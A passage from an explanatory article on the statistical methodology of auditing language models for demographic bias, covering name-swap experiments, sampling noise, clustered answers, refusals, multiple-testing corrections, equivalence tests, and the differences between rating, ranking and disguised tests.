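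Both models are now obsolete, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment still shows why an audit that compares candidates should randomize the rest of the list. It also suggests that an applicant could cheat by submitting a second, slightly weaker résumé under another name.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared three kinds of irrelevant detail across ten domains, including hiring, lending and healthcare. Each of its 3,000 short cases had two versions, which differed in a person's name or other demographic details, in the prestige of a source or credential, or in framing, such as "95% of patients survived" and "5% of patients died". Across 11 models, changing the prestige of a source or credential flipped 5.8% of decisions, changing the framing flipped 5.0%, and changing demographic details flipped 2.2%.

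These averages are hard to interpret because changing only the punctuation or swapping one word for a synonym also flipped about 5% of decisions, only slightly less than authority did on average and more than demographics did. The effect of authority was clearest in finance, where it flipped 22.6% of decisions (95% interval 15.7% to 31.5%), and it reached 10.9% in hiring, but each figure comes from only about 110 comparisons. A low flip rate also does not rule out a small demographic effect that always goes in the same direction, like the 2-point gap in GPT-3.5-turbo.

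### Model errors and changed questions

A changed answer is an error if the change to the prompt gave the model no reason to answer differently. The decoy effect is an error by this standard, because C's experience has no bearing on whether A or B is the better nurse. Most label effects are also errors, because the prompt defines each label, although a "yes" label that means no could confuse a careful person too.

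The order of a list sometimes carries information. Search engines put the most relevant results first, so a model might reasonably favor the first hotel in a list if the prompt does not say how the list was ordered. An auditor can test whether this explains the preference by stating in the prompt that the order is random. Any preference that remains is an error. Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents still favored some positions even when told to ignore position.

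The authority of a source is harder to classify. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's examples, a model changed its advice from "buy" to "hold" when the analysis of a company came from "a retail investor blog" instead of "JP Morgan's top analyst". The company's figures were the same, but an investor who cannot check them has some reason to consider the source. The researchers used software to compare the models' explanations for 140 flips and classed 80% of the flips as "reasoned". A flip counted as "reasoned" if the two explanations differed, even if the difference did not justify a new decision. A better test would state in both versions that an accountant had verified the figures.

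Adding an answer option changes the question. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) had models choose opioid doses for patients and added "Medium (2 weeks)" and "None of the above" to the possible answers. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 32.5 percentage points, although the patients' descriptions were identical. Demographic differences were small by comparison in all but one of the configurations tested. The study counts any departure from the original answers as an error, but a doctor forced to choose between two doses might also prefer a medium one once it is available. Deciding which of the new answers are wrong therefore takes medical judgment.

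## Sampling noise, statistical tests and null results

An audit's result would change slightly with another sample of the model's answers, other résumés, other names or another wording of the request. It could also change if the company that runs the model updates it. A confidence interval accounts only for the sources of variation that the auditor includes when calculating it, so the auditor has to decide which ones matter for the conclusion.

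### Sources of variation

| What varies | How to reduce or measure its influence |
|---|---|
| The model's answers to one prompt | Repeat the request |
| Base profiles | Use more profiles |
| Names | Use more names for each group |
| Wordings | Use more wordings |
| Model versions | Rerun the audit on each version |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes "prediction noise", the variation between answers to one question, from "data noise", the variation between questions. Prediction noise differs greatly between models. When Gillani and Baig sent each request for a physician five times, one model gave its most common choice 73% of the time and another 99%.

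Repeating a request reduces only the prediction noise. With n résumés and k draws under each name, the variance of the estimated gap is (D + P/k)/n. D is the variance of the name's true effect between résumés, and P is the variance of the difference between two single draws for one résumé. If the chances of a yes are 70% and 66%, P is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.43. Suppose the effect also varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so D is 0.01:

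| Résumés | Draws per name | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1.2 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | 1.0 point |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.67 points |

The second and fourth audits cost the same, but the one with more résumés is almost twice as precise. An auditor who has only 100 résumés should still repeat the requests, because most of the error in the first row is prediction noise. Wang also found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in comparisons of models on benchmarks. On a programming benchmark with 164 questions, two models' scores had to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if the analysis ignored that both models had answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers lowered this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

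Rerunning a whole audit on the same 100 résumés also measures only prediction noise. A model that always gives the same answers would produce the same gap every time, although another 100 résumés might produce a different one. That variation between sets of résumés doesn't matter to an employer who only wants to know about the original 100 applicants.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero, because the model's scores for possible tokens can vary slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that keeps three digits would round 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 would again give 1.00. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01.

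*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the order changes. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which the software adds numbers. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these differences can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close. At temperature zero, these close cases are also the ones where a name can change the answer.

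Hoffstedde and colleagues unintentionally measured this noise in their study of Japanese hiring. After their privacy filter removed the names, the prompts for men and women were identical. The paired scores still differed 17% of the time at temperature zero, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.57 on the ten-point scale. The average advantage for women's names in the main experiment was only 0.16 points, which the study could detect because it averaged thousands of pairs.

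Companies can also change the system behind a model's name. OpenAI warns that identical requests may get different answers over time, and it has offered a "system fingerprint" to help users notice changes, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. The auditor's own software can also hide variation. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that some tools save answers and return the saved copy when a request is repeated. Five copies of one answer would look like perfect consistency, so the auditor should switch this feature off.

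### Reading probabilities instead of repeating requests

Auditors can get the probability of each possible next token from some services and from any model they run themselves. If the whole answer is one token, such as "yes" or "no", a single request gives the chance of a yes. Two requests would give the 70% for Emily Walsh and the 66% for Lakisha Washington, which would otherwise take about 1,000 requests under each name to estimate well.

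In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) collected 1.9 billion data points on 16 models by swapping the names of politicians, countries and companies in about 1,000 sentence templates per task. They gave each answer label a weight and averaged the weights using the probabilities the model assigned to the labels. If "positive" counts as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "negative" as −1, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

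The method is harder to apply to a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of "yes" depends on the reasoning. The auditor has to sample several chains of reasoning and average over them. Even without reasoning, the first token's probabilities may not match the answer the model writes. The probabilities also vary slightly between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Knowing the exact probability for each of 100 résumés also doesn't remove the sampling noise that comes from having only 100 résumés.

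### A worked protocol

Mozo Quesada and colleagues combined several of these checks in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, their audit of models that choose from a fixed list of options. They collected 1,638,000 decisions from twelve models, one of which they also tested with its reasoning switched off. Most of the questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. In one item, the model is told only that a neighborhood has a rich part and a poor part, then asked who takes drugs there. It can pick the poor, the rich or an option for not answering. Not answering is correct because the text gives no evidence.

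The researchers asked every BBQ question twice, swapping the first two options the second time. They then reran ten of the thirteen setups with the questions shuffled, which changed the questions in each batch, and again with a fixed batch size. They calculated each bias score both from the models' choices and from the probabilities behind those choices.

The reruns made it possible to tell position effects from noise. The table shows the share of BBQ choices that changed, as a range over the benchmark's eleven categories:

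| Model | After swapping two options | Between two shuffled reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Von | 0% | 0% |
| Clef | 5.4–9.5% | 0–0.1% |
| Nimble-9B | 13.2–25.2% | 0.1–0.8% |
| Laya | 22.2–32.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.3–72.6% | 2.4–4.2% |

Across all ten setups, shuffling changed 0.52% of the choices, and fixing the batch size changed the same percentage. Eight of the thirteen setups included a confidence value for each choice. The researchers reran seven of these eight, and none of the 454,372 choices with a confidence of at least 0.7 changed between the two shuffled runs. An auditor with a limited budget can therefore use most repeat runs for uncertain cases.

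Of the 143 bias scores (13 setups in 11 categories), 97 differed significantly from zero, and 94 of those followed the stereotype. Chance alone would produce about seven significant scores.

Reading the probabilities as well as the choices made the most difference for Jev, the commercial model. It did not pick a group in 99.5% of the ambiguous BBQ items, so its choices showed almost no bias. But when asked who spoke proper English, it gave a probability of 0.64 to not answering, 0.36 to a judge and 0.00 to a line cook. In all eleven categories, its probabilities leaned further toward the stereotype than its choices did. This could affect a company that uses the probabilities to rank people, though not one that uses only the top answer.

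### Answers that come in clusters

Suppose an auditor sends 40 résumés 25 times each and gets 1,000 answers. Answers about the same résumé tend to agree, because a strong résumé gets mostly yeses and a weak one mostly noes. The intraclass correlation, r, measures this as the share of the total variance that lies between résumés. With m answers per résumé, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect:

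design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies it to m = 25 and r = 0.1 and gets 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 1,000 answers therefore carry as much information as 294 independent ones (1,000/3.4), and the correct confidence interval is 1.8 times (√3.4) as wide as one that ignores the clusters.

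No matter how many answers the model gives about a résumé, together they are worth at most 1/r independent answers. With a correlation of r = 0.1, this limit is 10, so the 40 résumés can never be worth more than 400 independent answers. The correlation is often higher. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings of one item were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, had 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones.

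In matched pairs, the résumé's overall strength cancels out, so the relevant r is the correlation of the differences between the two answers. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI code editing, calculates r as the share of the variance of the paired differences that lies between tasks. In the earlier example with 100 résumés and 100 draws, this share is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.43) = 0.02. The design effect is about 3.2, so the 10,000 pairs are equivalent to about 3,100 independent ones. Using the correlation of the answers themselves would make the interval far too wide. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about comparing models that all answered the same prompts.

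### Random effects for names and profiles

Requests that share a name also form a cluster. Suppose each name shifts the chance of a yes by its own amount, with a standard deviation of 3 points, for reasons unrelated to race. With four names per group, these shifts alone give the gap between the groups a standard error of √(9/4 + 9/4) = 2.1 points, however many requests the auditor sends. With 20 names per group, the standard error falls to 0.9 points.

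A mixed-effects model includes such shifts in the analysis:

answer = average + effect of the group + shift for this name + shift for this profile + noise

The shifts are called random effects because the statistical model treats the names and profiles as random draws from larger populations. It estimates how widely the shifts vary and widens the interval for the group's effect accordingly. Hoffstedde and colleagues used random effects for the résumé, the name pair and the language model, and estimated a 0.16-point advantage for women's names, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.20.

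Estimating random effects requires enough names or models to measure how much they vary. Lin suggests using at least about 20 models for a stable estimate, and advises treating results from fewer than five as a description of those models only. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested five, so their result is only weak evidence about other models.

When Vohra and Ravikiran added four times as much data to one of their hiring comparisons, a mixed-effects model gave an interval for the new data that was five times wider than the original. Each name signals only one race, and the model had attributed variation to the names in a way that obscured the effect of race. The researchers switched to a simpler analysis that clustered answers by list and used it for both the old and new data. Leaving out each of their 40 name pairs in turn barely changed the results.

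### Missing answers

Dropping refusals biases a comparison if the treatment affects who gets refused. Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 applicants when their résumés carry white names. Under Black names it recommends the same 60, but it refuses to evaluate ten of the 40 it would otherwise reject. An auditor who drops the refusals compares 60/100 = 60% with 60/90 = 67% and reports a 7-point advantage for Black names, even though no applicant was more likely to be recommended under a Black name.

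The auditor can retry failed requests under a fixed rule and report the refusal rate for each group as a result of its own. What to do with the remaining refusals depends on the question:

- If the employer's software would not advance a refused applicant, the auditor should count a refusal as a no. Both groups then get 60%.
- The auditor can compare only the 90 résumés that got an answer under both names. The gap is zero, but the result applies only to those résumés.
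- The auditor can calculate bounds by counting all the refusals first as noes and then as yeses. The rate for Black names lies between 60% and 70%, so the gap lies between 0 and 10 points.

In the Japanese study, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests without names. These refusals could not depend on gender, since the prompts for men and women were identical, but they did depend on the filter, so the résumés GPT-4o scored might have differed from the rest. Bounds on the average score would have been too wide to help, because with 42% of scores missing on a scale from 1 to 10, they span 0.42 × 9 = 3.8 points. Hoffstedde and colleagues therefore left GPT-4o out of that part of the analysis and limited the conclusion to the other four models.

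Gillani and Baig retried each unusable reply up to twice. Before collecting data, they planned to exclude any combination of model and experiment with a failure rate above 5%. Mistral 7B failed in 32% of the repeated requests that measured consistency. They also tested whether failures depended on the physicians' attributes and found no relationship.

Some failures come from the auditor's software rather than the model. Four of the models tested by Mozo Quesada and colleagues sometimes answered with the text of an option instead of its letter. The researchers recovered the 65,562 such answers that exactly matched an option and excluded the rest.

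### Many comparisons

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true effect were zero. Auditors usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three domains and three forms of question. If no effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%.

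The Holm correction keeps the chance of at least one false positive across all the tests below 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. Among the 13 hypotheses Gillani and Baig tested, the interaction between gender and ethnicity had the second-largest p-value, about 0.050. The correction doubled it to 0.099, which is not significant.

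The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Vohra and Ravikiran used it, and none of their 36 comparisons remained significant. In hiring, for example, models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. The 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.092 just excludes zero, so the difference would have looked like a finding if this had been the only test.

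A correction for multiple testing works only if the auditor counts every test. Trying another wording or model costs a few dollars, so an auditor could keep going until something looks significant. Lin recommends registering the prompts, models, settings and analysis in advance, naming a few main tests and labeling everything else as exploratory. The plan should also state when to stop collecting data. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is reasonable, but stopping once the result is significant makes false alarms more common.

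### Could the audit have found an effect?

A nonsignificant result is weak evidence of no effect if the audit was too small to detect a realistic one. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that would give a significant result in, say, 80% of such audits. It is about 2.8 times the standard error. In the first example, an audit of 100 résumés with one draw per name could reliably detect only gaps of at least 19 points, while an audit of 10,000 résumés could detect gaps as small as 1.9 points.

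Vohra and Ravikiran were looking for a ranking penalty of 0.067 places in a list of four, the size reported in the benchmark on charitable aid. With their original hiring data, they could reliably detect only penalties of about 0.25 places or more.

They also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether the analysis would recover them:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
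|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates track the sizes of the planted effects, but the intervals exclude zero only for the two largest effects. The researchers acknowledge that these checks do not cover effects as small as the ones in dispute. Gillani and Baig also planted effects, but in simulated answers. Their test can reveal mistakes in the analysis software, but it cannot show whether the names affect real models' answers.

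A placebo treatment checks for false alarms. The auditor changes something that should have no effect and runs the usual analysis. Vohra and Ravikiran built lists in which all four applicants had names of the same race and gender, then assigned the names to made-up groups. A significant difference between these groups would point to a flaw in the design.

In the physician audit, a placebo test found that individual names mattered. It rejected the hypothesis that names signaling the same gender and ethnicity had the same effect (p < 0.001).

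### Testing whether an effect is small

An ordinary test can find evidence that an effect exists, but failing to find it is not evidence that the effect is small. An equivalence test addresses that question directly. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the true effect lies inside it. At the usual 5% level, the effect passes if its whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, at 5% each.)

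Gillani and Baig set a margin of 1.5 percentage points in either direction. In their comparison of East Asian and white names, the estimate was +0.25 points, with a 95% interval from −0.84 to 1.34. The interval's width implies a standard error of 2.18/3.92 = 0.56, so the 90% interval is 0.25 ± 1.645 × 0.56. The table applies the same calculation to two other comparisons:

| Comparison | Estimate | p-value for "no effect" | 90% interval | Conclusion |
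|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian and white names | +0.25 | 0.65 | −0.66 to 1.16 | Smaller than the margin |
| Black men's and white men's names | +0.52 | 0.51 | −0.77 to 1.81 | Undecided |
| South Asian and white names | +2.88 | Below 0.001 | 1.93 to 3.83 | Larger than the margin |

The first two effects are both far from significant, but only the first passes the equivalence test. The data on Black men's names are compatible with both no effect and an advantage of 1.8 points, so the auditor should report the result as inconclusive. The researchers compared nine combinations of gender and ethnicity with white men, and none passed the equivalence test.

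An effect can also be significant and pass an equivalence test. Vohra and Ravikiran found a 0.047-point rating advantage that is significantly above zero without the correction for multiple tests. Its 90% interval ends at 0.084, inside their margin of 0.090, which they took from the effect published for charitable aid. For the ranking penalty, they had to collect more data. The 95% interval for the effect of a Black name in hiring ran from −0.090 to 0.134 places with 150 lists and from −0.044 to 0.060 with 750, when the effect passed with a margin of 0.067. They disclosed that they decided to add the lists after seeing the first result. The conclusion covers only hiring, because the lending and triage data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as that margin.

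Choosing the margin requires judging how large an effect matters. In a list of five physicians, each has an average 20% chance of being recommended, so a change of 1.5 percentage points is 7.5% of a physician's recommendations, which the physician might not consider negligible. Auditors need to fix the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose one wide enough to count any effect as negligible.

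### Repeating an audit after a model update

An audit's result applies to the version of the model the auditor tested. To find out whether an update changed the effect of a name, an auditor can send the same prompts to the new version. If the prompts have changed as well, the auditor cannot tell whether the update or the new prompts caused a difference in the results.

Gillani and Baig designed their audit for this purpose. They generated the 3,024 lists of physicians once and recorded a hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered it. Their software checks the hash and can run the audit on a new model with one command. They also used their pilot with four Claude models to predict those models' choices in every list, and stored the predictions with a date so that a later full run can test them.

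Lin recommends keeping the exact prompts, the complete answers, the settings, the model version and the date. Another researcher can use the complete answers to check how the auditor handled refusals and odd formats, even after the company has withdrawn the model.

The auditor should test the change between versions directly. Suppose the gap between two groups of names is 3.0 points in the old version and 1.5 in the new one, each with a standard error of 1.0. Only the first gap is significant, but this does not show that the update reduced the gap. If the two estimates are independent, the estimated reduction is 1.5 points with a standard error of √2 ≈ 1.4, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.3 to 4.3. Comparing the versions résumé by résumé may narrow that interval, which is another reason to keep the same prompts.

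Frozen prompts can lose their value once published, because developers may train new models on them, deliberately or not. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test prompts under controlled access. An auditor could publish half of the résumés and keep the other half private, then check whether the effect of the names falls by the same amount in both halves.

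## Rating, ranking and tests the model can recognize

Audits that change only a name have produced conflicting results. Gaebler and colleagues found that models rated teaching applicants slightly higher under women's and minority names. In the same year, *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) found that models gave worse advice for women and Black people, and the worst for Black women. Two studies from 2026 tested whether the way an auditor asks the question could explain such conflicts.

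### The conflicting audits

Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 for numbers, such as the salary to offer a named applicant, the price to offer a named seller for a bicycle, or a named candidate's chance of winning an election. They put 40 names into 42 prompts and sent each combination 100 times, for 168,000 answers. In most scenarios, the gaps between the answers for different names disappeared when the prompt included a reference number, such as the applicant's previous salary.

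In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had five models write more than two million emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. The prompts gave a first name, usually a job title and sometimes a phrase such as "highly qualified", but no résumé, so the model had to choose the outcome. Within each model, acceptance rates differed by at most 3.8 percentage points between groups. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three of the five models, and Black women had a rate significantly above average in three.

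*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists these three audits and five others. Tamkin and colleagues found an advantage for women and minorities in yes-or-no decisions. Lippens (2024) and Armstrong and colleagues (2024) each had GPT-3.5 rate one candidate at a time and found penalties. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) and An, Huang and colleagues (2025) found effects in both directions. The table adds two audits from 2026, one by Gao and colleagues and one by Keita and colleagues.

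| Audit | Year | Task | Candidates per prompt | Models | Groups favored or penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 2023 | Yes or no | One | Claude 2.0 | Favored women and minorities |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 2024 | Rating | One | 11 | Favored women and minorities |
| An and colleagues | 2024 | Acceptance or rejection email | One | 5 | Penalized Hispanic men; some models favored Black women |
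| Salinas and colleagues | 2024 | Salary, price or chance of success | One | 6 | Penalized women and Black people |
| Lippens; Armstrong and colleagues | 2024 | Rating | One | GPT-3.5 | Penalized women or minorities |
| Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues | 2024 | Choice; salary | Several; one | GPT-3.5, Llama-3-70B | Favored women in choices, penalized them in salaries |
| An, Huang and colleagues | 2025 | Rating | Several | 5 | Favored women, penalized Black men |
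| Gao and colleagues | 2026 | Yes or no | One | 14 | GPT-3.5 favored white and male names; most later models favored Black and female names |
| Keita and colleagues | 2026 | Salary | One | 5 | Favored men |

Differences between models cannot fully explain the conflict, because studies on both sides tested GPT-3.5. They may have used different versions of it, though. The number of candidates per prompt cannot explain the conflict either, because audits that showed one candidate at a time found both advantages and penalties.

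The kind of answer requested may matter more. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues found that two models preferred women when choosing among several candidates but assigned women lower salaries than men when considering one candidate at a time. That comparison changed both the task and the number of candidates, so it cannot show which caused the reversal. Lukk points out that no earlier audit had varied only the task.

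The way a prompt signals group membership can also change the result. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues sent models 14.8 million prompts that signaled the same groups in different ways. The signals' effects on the models' answers only partly overlapped, and the apparent bias differed in size and direction.

### The same appeals in three tasks

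In July 2026, Lukk published results for 14 models that judged the same appeals for money. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using about 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns as a guide to their length and content. Each appeal appeared under names from four racial groups and two genders, making 600 versions. Lukk took the 40 full names from the ratings by Elder and Hayes, choosing names that people had rated as about equally competent and hardworking.

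The models rated the priority of a single appeal from 1 to 5, ranked two to five appeals, and divided $10,000 among two to five appeals. The table shows how each group fared in the first two tasks compared with white claimants. Negative numbers mean worse treatment, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Group | Rating, in points | Ranking, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No detectable effect |
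| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

The effect clearly reversed direction only for Asian claimants. The advantage for Black claimants disappeared in the rankings but did not become a penalty, and the penalty for Hispanic claimants could be due to chance. The effects were also small. The penalty of 0.067 places for Asian claimants is equivalent to moving them down one place in about one list out of 15. Still, an auditor who used only ratings would have reported that the models favored Asian claimants, the opposite of what an auditor would have reported from rankings alone.

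### How a disguised test works

Lukk presented the lists in two ways. A transparent test repeats the same appeal under names from different groups, so the comparison is obvious. A disguised test uses a different appeal for each name, as a real list would. The auditor can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the appeal in a single disguised prompt, but can do so by balancing the names across several prompts.

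Lukk used a Graeco-Latin square. Like an ordinary Latin square, it puts each name group in each position once. It also puts each appeal in each position once and pairs each group with each appeal once. With four groups and four appeals, this takes four prompts.

Suppose a model divides $10,000 among four appeals that differ in urgency. It gives $4,000 to appeal 1, $3,000 to appeal 2, $2,000 to appeal 3 and $1,000 to appeal 4. It then adds $300 for whichever appeal comes first and subtracts $100 from each of the others. Finally, it subtracts $150 if the name is Asian and adds $50 if it is not. The square used for FairFund-Bench would give these amounts:

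| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, appeal 1: $4,350 | Black, appeal 2: $2,950 | Hispanic, appeal 3: $1,950 | Asian, appeal 4: $750 |
| 2 | Black, appeal 3: $2,350 | White, appeal 4: $950 | Asian, appeal 1: $3,750 | Hispanic, appeal 2: $2,950 |
| 3 | Hispanic, appeal 4: $1,350 | Asian, appeal 3: $1,750 | White, appeal 2: $2,950 | Black, appeal 1: $3,950 |
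| 4 | Asian, appeal 2: $3,150 | Hispanic, appeal 1: $3,950 | Black, appeal 4: $950 | White, appeal 3: $1,950 |

In the first prompt, the white claimant gets $3,600 more than the Asian one, mostly because their appeals and positions differ. Over all four prompts, the Asian claimants average (750 + 3,750 + 1,750 + 3,150)/4 = $2,350, and each of the other groups averages $2,550. The $200 difference is exactly the effect of the name, because every group had each appeal and each position once.

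This calculation assumes that the effects are additive. If being listed first helped only appeal 1, the white claimants would get the whole benefit, because appeal 1 comes first only in the prompt where it has a white name. To reduce this risk, Lukk changed which groups and appeals filled the square from one set of prompts to the next.

### Equal shares in transparent tests

When the appeals differed only in the race or gender that the name signaled, nearly every model split the money equally, and the median model did so in 100% of prompts. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, with equal splits in only 32% to 38% of the prompts that varied race. In disguised tests, the median rate of equal splits fell to 2% for race and 28% for gender.

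The average gap between racial groups was $36 in transparent tests and $121 in disguised ones. For gender, the gaps were $25 and $102. The racial lists had four claimants, so the average share was $2,500, and the $121 gap was about 5% of it.

Some of the increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the sizes of the models' gaps and ignored their direction, so random gaps could not cancel. If names had no effect but chance gave each model's estimated gap a standard deviation of $100, the average size would be about $80. Chance has much less influence on the transparent figure, because an equal split makes the gap exactly zero. Since the average ignores direction, the $121 shows how far apart the groups were on average, but not which group the models favored.

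The reason for a claimant's hardship mattered far more than the claimant's name. Claimants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more on average than those who had made a bad choice, who in turn got $691 more than those with a stigmatized problem such as heavy drinking. Lukk's prompts asked the models to judge "funding priority", which gave them a reason to consider such differences.

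### When the model must choose

The ranking prompts in FairFund-Bench did not allow ties, but some models gave them anyway. When four appeals differed only in the race suggested by the name, 6.8% of the rankings contained ties, compared with 0.06% when the appeals were different. Lukk left these answers out, but including them as ties changed the racial gaps in the rankings by at most 0.002 places. This result does not show how the other models would have ranked the appeals if the prompt had allowed ties.

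In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested the effect of this choice on nine open models. They made 620 versions of 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney. An extra section about activities and interests suggested that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese, or gave no hint of ethnicity. The models compared each résumé that had this section with the same résumé without it, in both orders.

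When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs equal. The models overwhelmingly picked the résumé listed first when the prompt didn't allow ties. They also tended to prefer résumés with the extra section, most often when it suggested no particular background. In comparisons with Anglo applicants, forced choices produced a selection ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination under the four-fifths rule, but the disparity vanished when Chen and Xiao allowed ties.

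A forced choice can make a trivial preference look decisive, because the model has to pick someone even if it barely prefers that candidate to the others. Allowing ties can hide a slight preference, because the model can report a tie instead. When the same models scored résumés one at a time, any disadvantage shared by the minority groups was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100.

### The follow-up in hiring, lending and triage

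In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They took 12 résumés, 12 credit applications and 12 emergency cases from *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, and paired each with Lukk's 40 names. They sent 40,726 requests to two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B, and three commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked lists of four. Unlike Lukk, the researchers allowed ties.

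None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, for example, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white names (95% interval −0.5 to 0.2).

The main test, which the researchers had chosen in advance, compared how Black names fared in hiring when models rated applicants and when models ranked them. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported. This was also a weak test of the reversal because Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black names. For Asian names, the interval was even wider, from −0.29 to 0.24.

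The equivalence tests provide stronger evidence. With Lukk's 0.090-point rating advantage for Black names and 0.067-place ranking penalty for Asian names as margins, they gave these results:

| Effect in the aid appeals | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advantage of 0.090 points | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ranking penalty of 0.067 places | Excluded for Black names | Not excluded | Not excluded |

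The exclusion in the hiring rankings applies to Black names, so it does not cover the published penalty, which was for Asian names. In lending and triage, the audit could reliably detect only penalties of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so it could easily have missed one of 0.067 places.

The results rule out an advantage of 0.090 points, but not a smaller one. In lending, models rated applicants with Black names 0.045 points higher (95% interval 0.016 to 0.074), almost the same as the 0.047 points in hiring. The lending result has a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, but it would have needed one below 0.05/36 = 0.0014 to survive the correction for 36 tests on its own. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the data fit a small, consistent advantage. In triage, however, the estimate was only 0.003 points. In a hiring test that the researchers describe as exploratory, two models'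 advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points when reasoning was turned on.

They also gave the five models Lukk's original appeals. The ranking penalty for Asian names was 0.064 places and the rating advantage for Black names was 0.193 points. Both effects were in the same direction as Lukk's results, but both intervals included zero, so they only weakly support the original finding. If the results for aid differ from those for hiring, the cause could be the subject, the way Lukk wrote the appeals or the ban on ties.

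### Effects created by the audit

Some of the largest effects in the follow-up came from the audit's own design. The first-listed applicant, for example, had an advantage of 0.11 places, which is larger than the 0.067-place penalty in dispute. Vohra and Ravikiran had balanced the positions, so this advantage could not distort their comparison of names.

But they failed to balance the names across applications when they tested new wordings of the instructions. Under the original wording, hiring applications with Black names averaged 3.20 points and those with white names 3.15. Under one new wording, the averages were 3.01 and 3.43. The new wording seemed to turn a slight advantage for Black names into a penalty of 0.42 points.

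The two groups of names had appeared on different applications, because the schedule for the new wordings tied particular names to particular applications and put more of the Black names on weak ones. Under the original wording, those applications would have averaged 2.96 for the Black names and 3.39 for the white ones, a gap of 0.43 points. The new wording had changed the gap by only 0.01. When the researchers reassigned the names so that each application had the same number from every group, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for white ones.

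This error is easy to miss because a random or rotating schedule that is balanced across the full audit can be unbalanced in part of it. An auditor can check for it by using scores from the original wording to compare the average quality of the applications given to each group.

### Can models tell that they are being tested?

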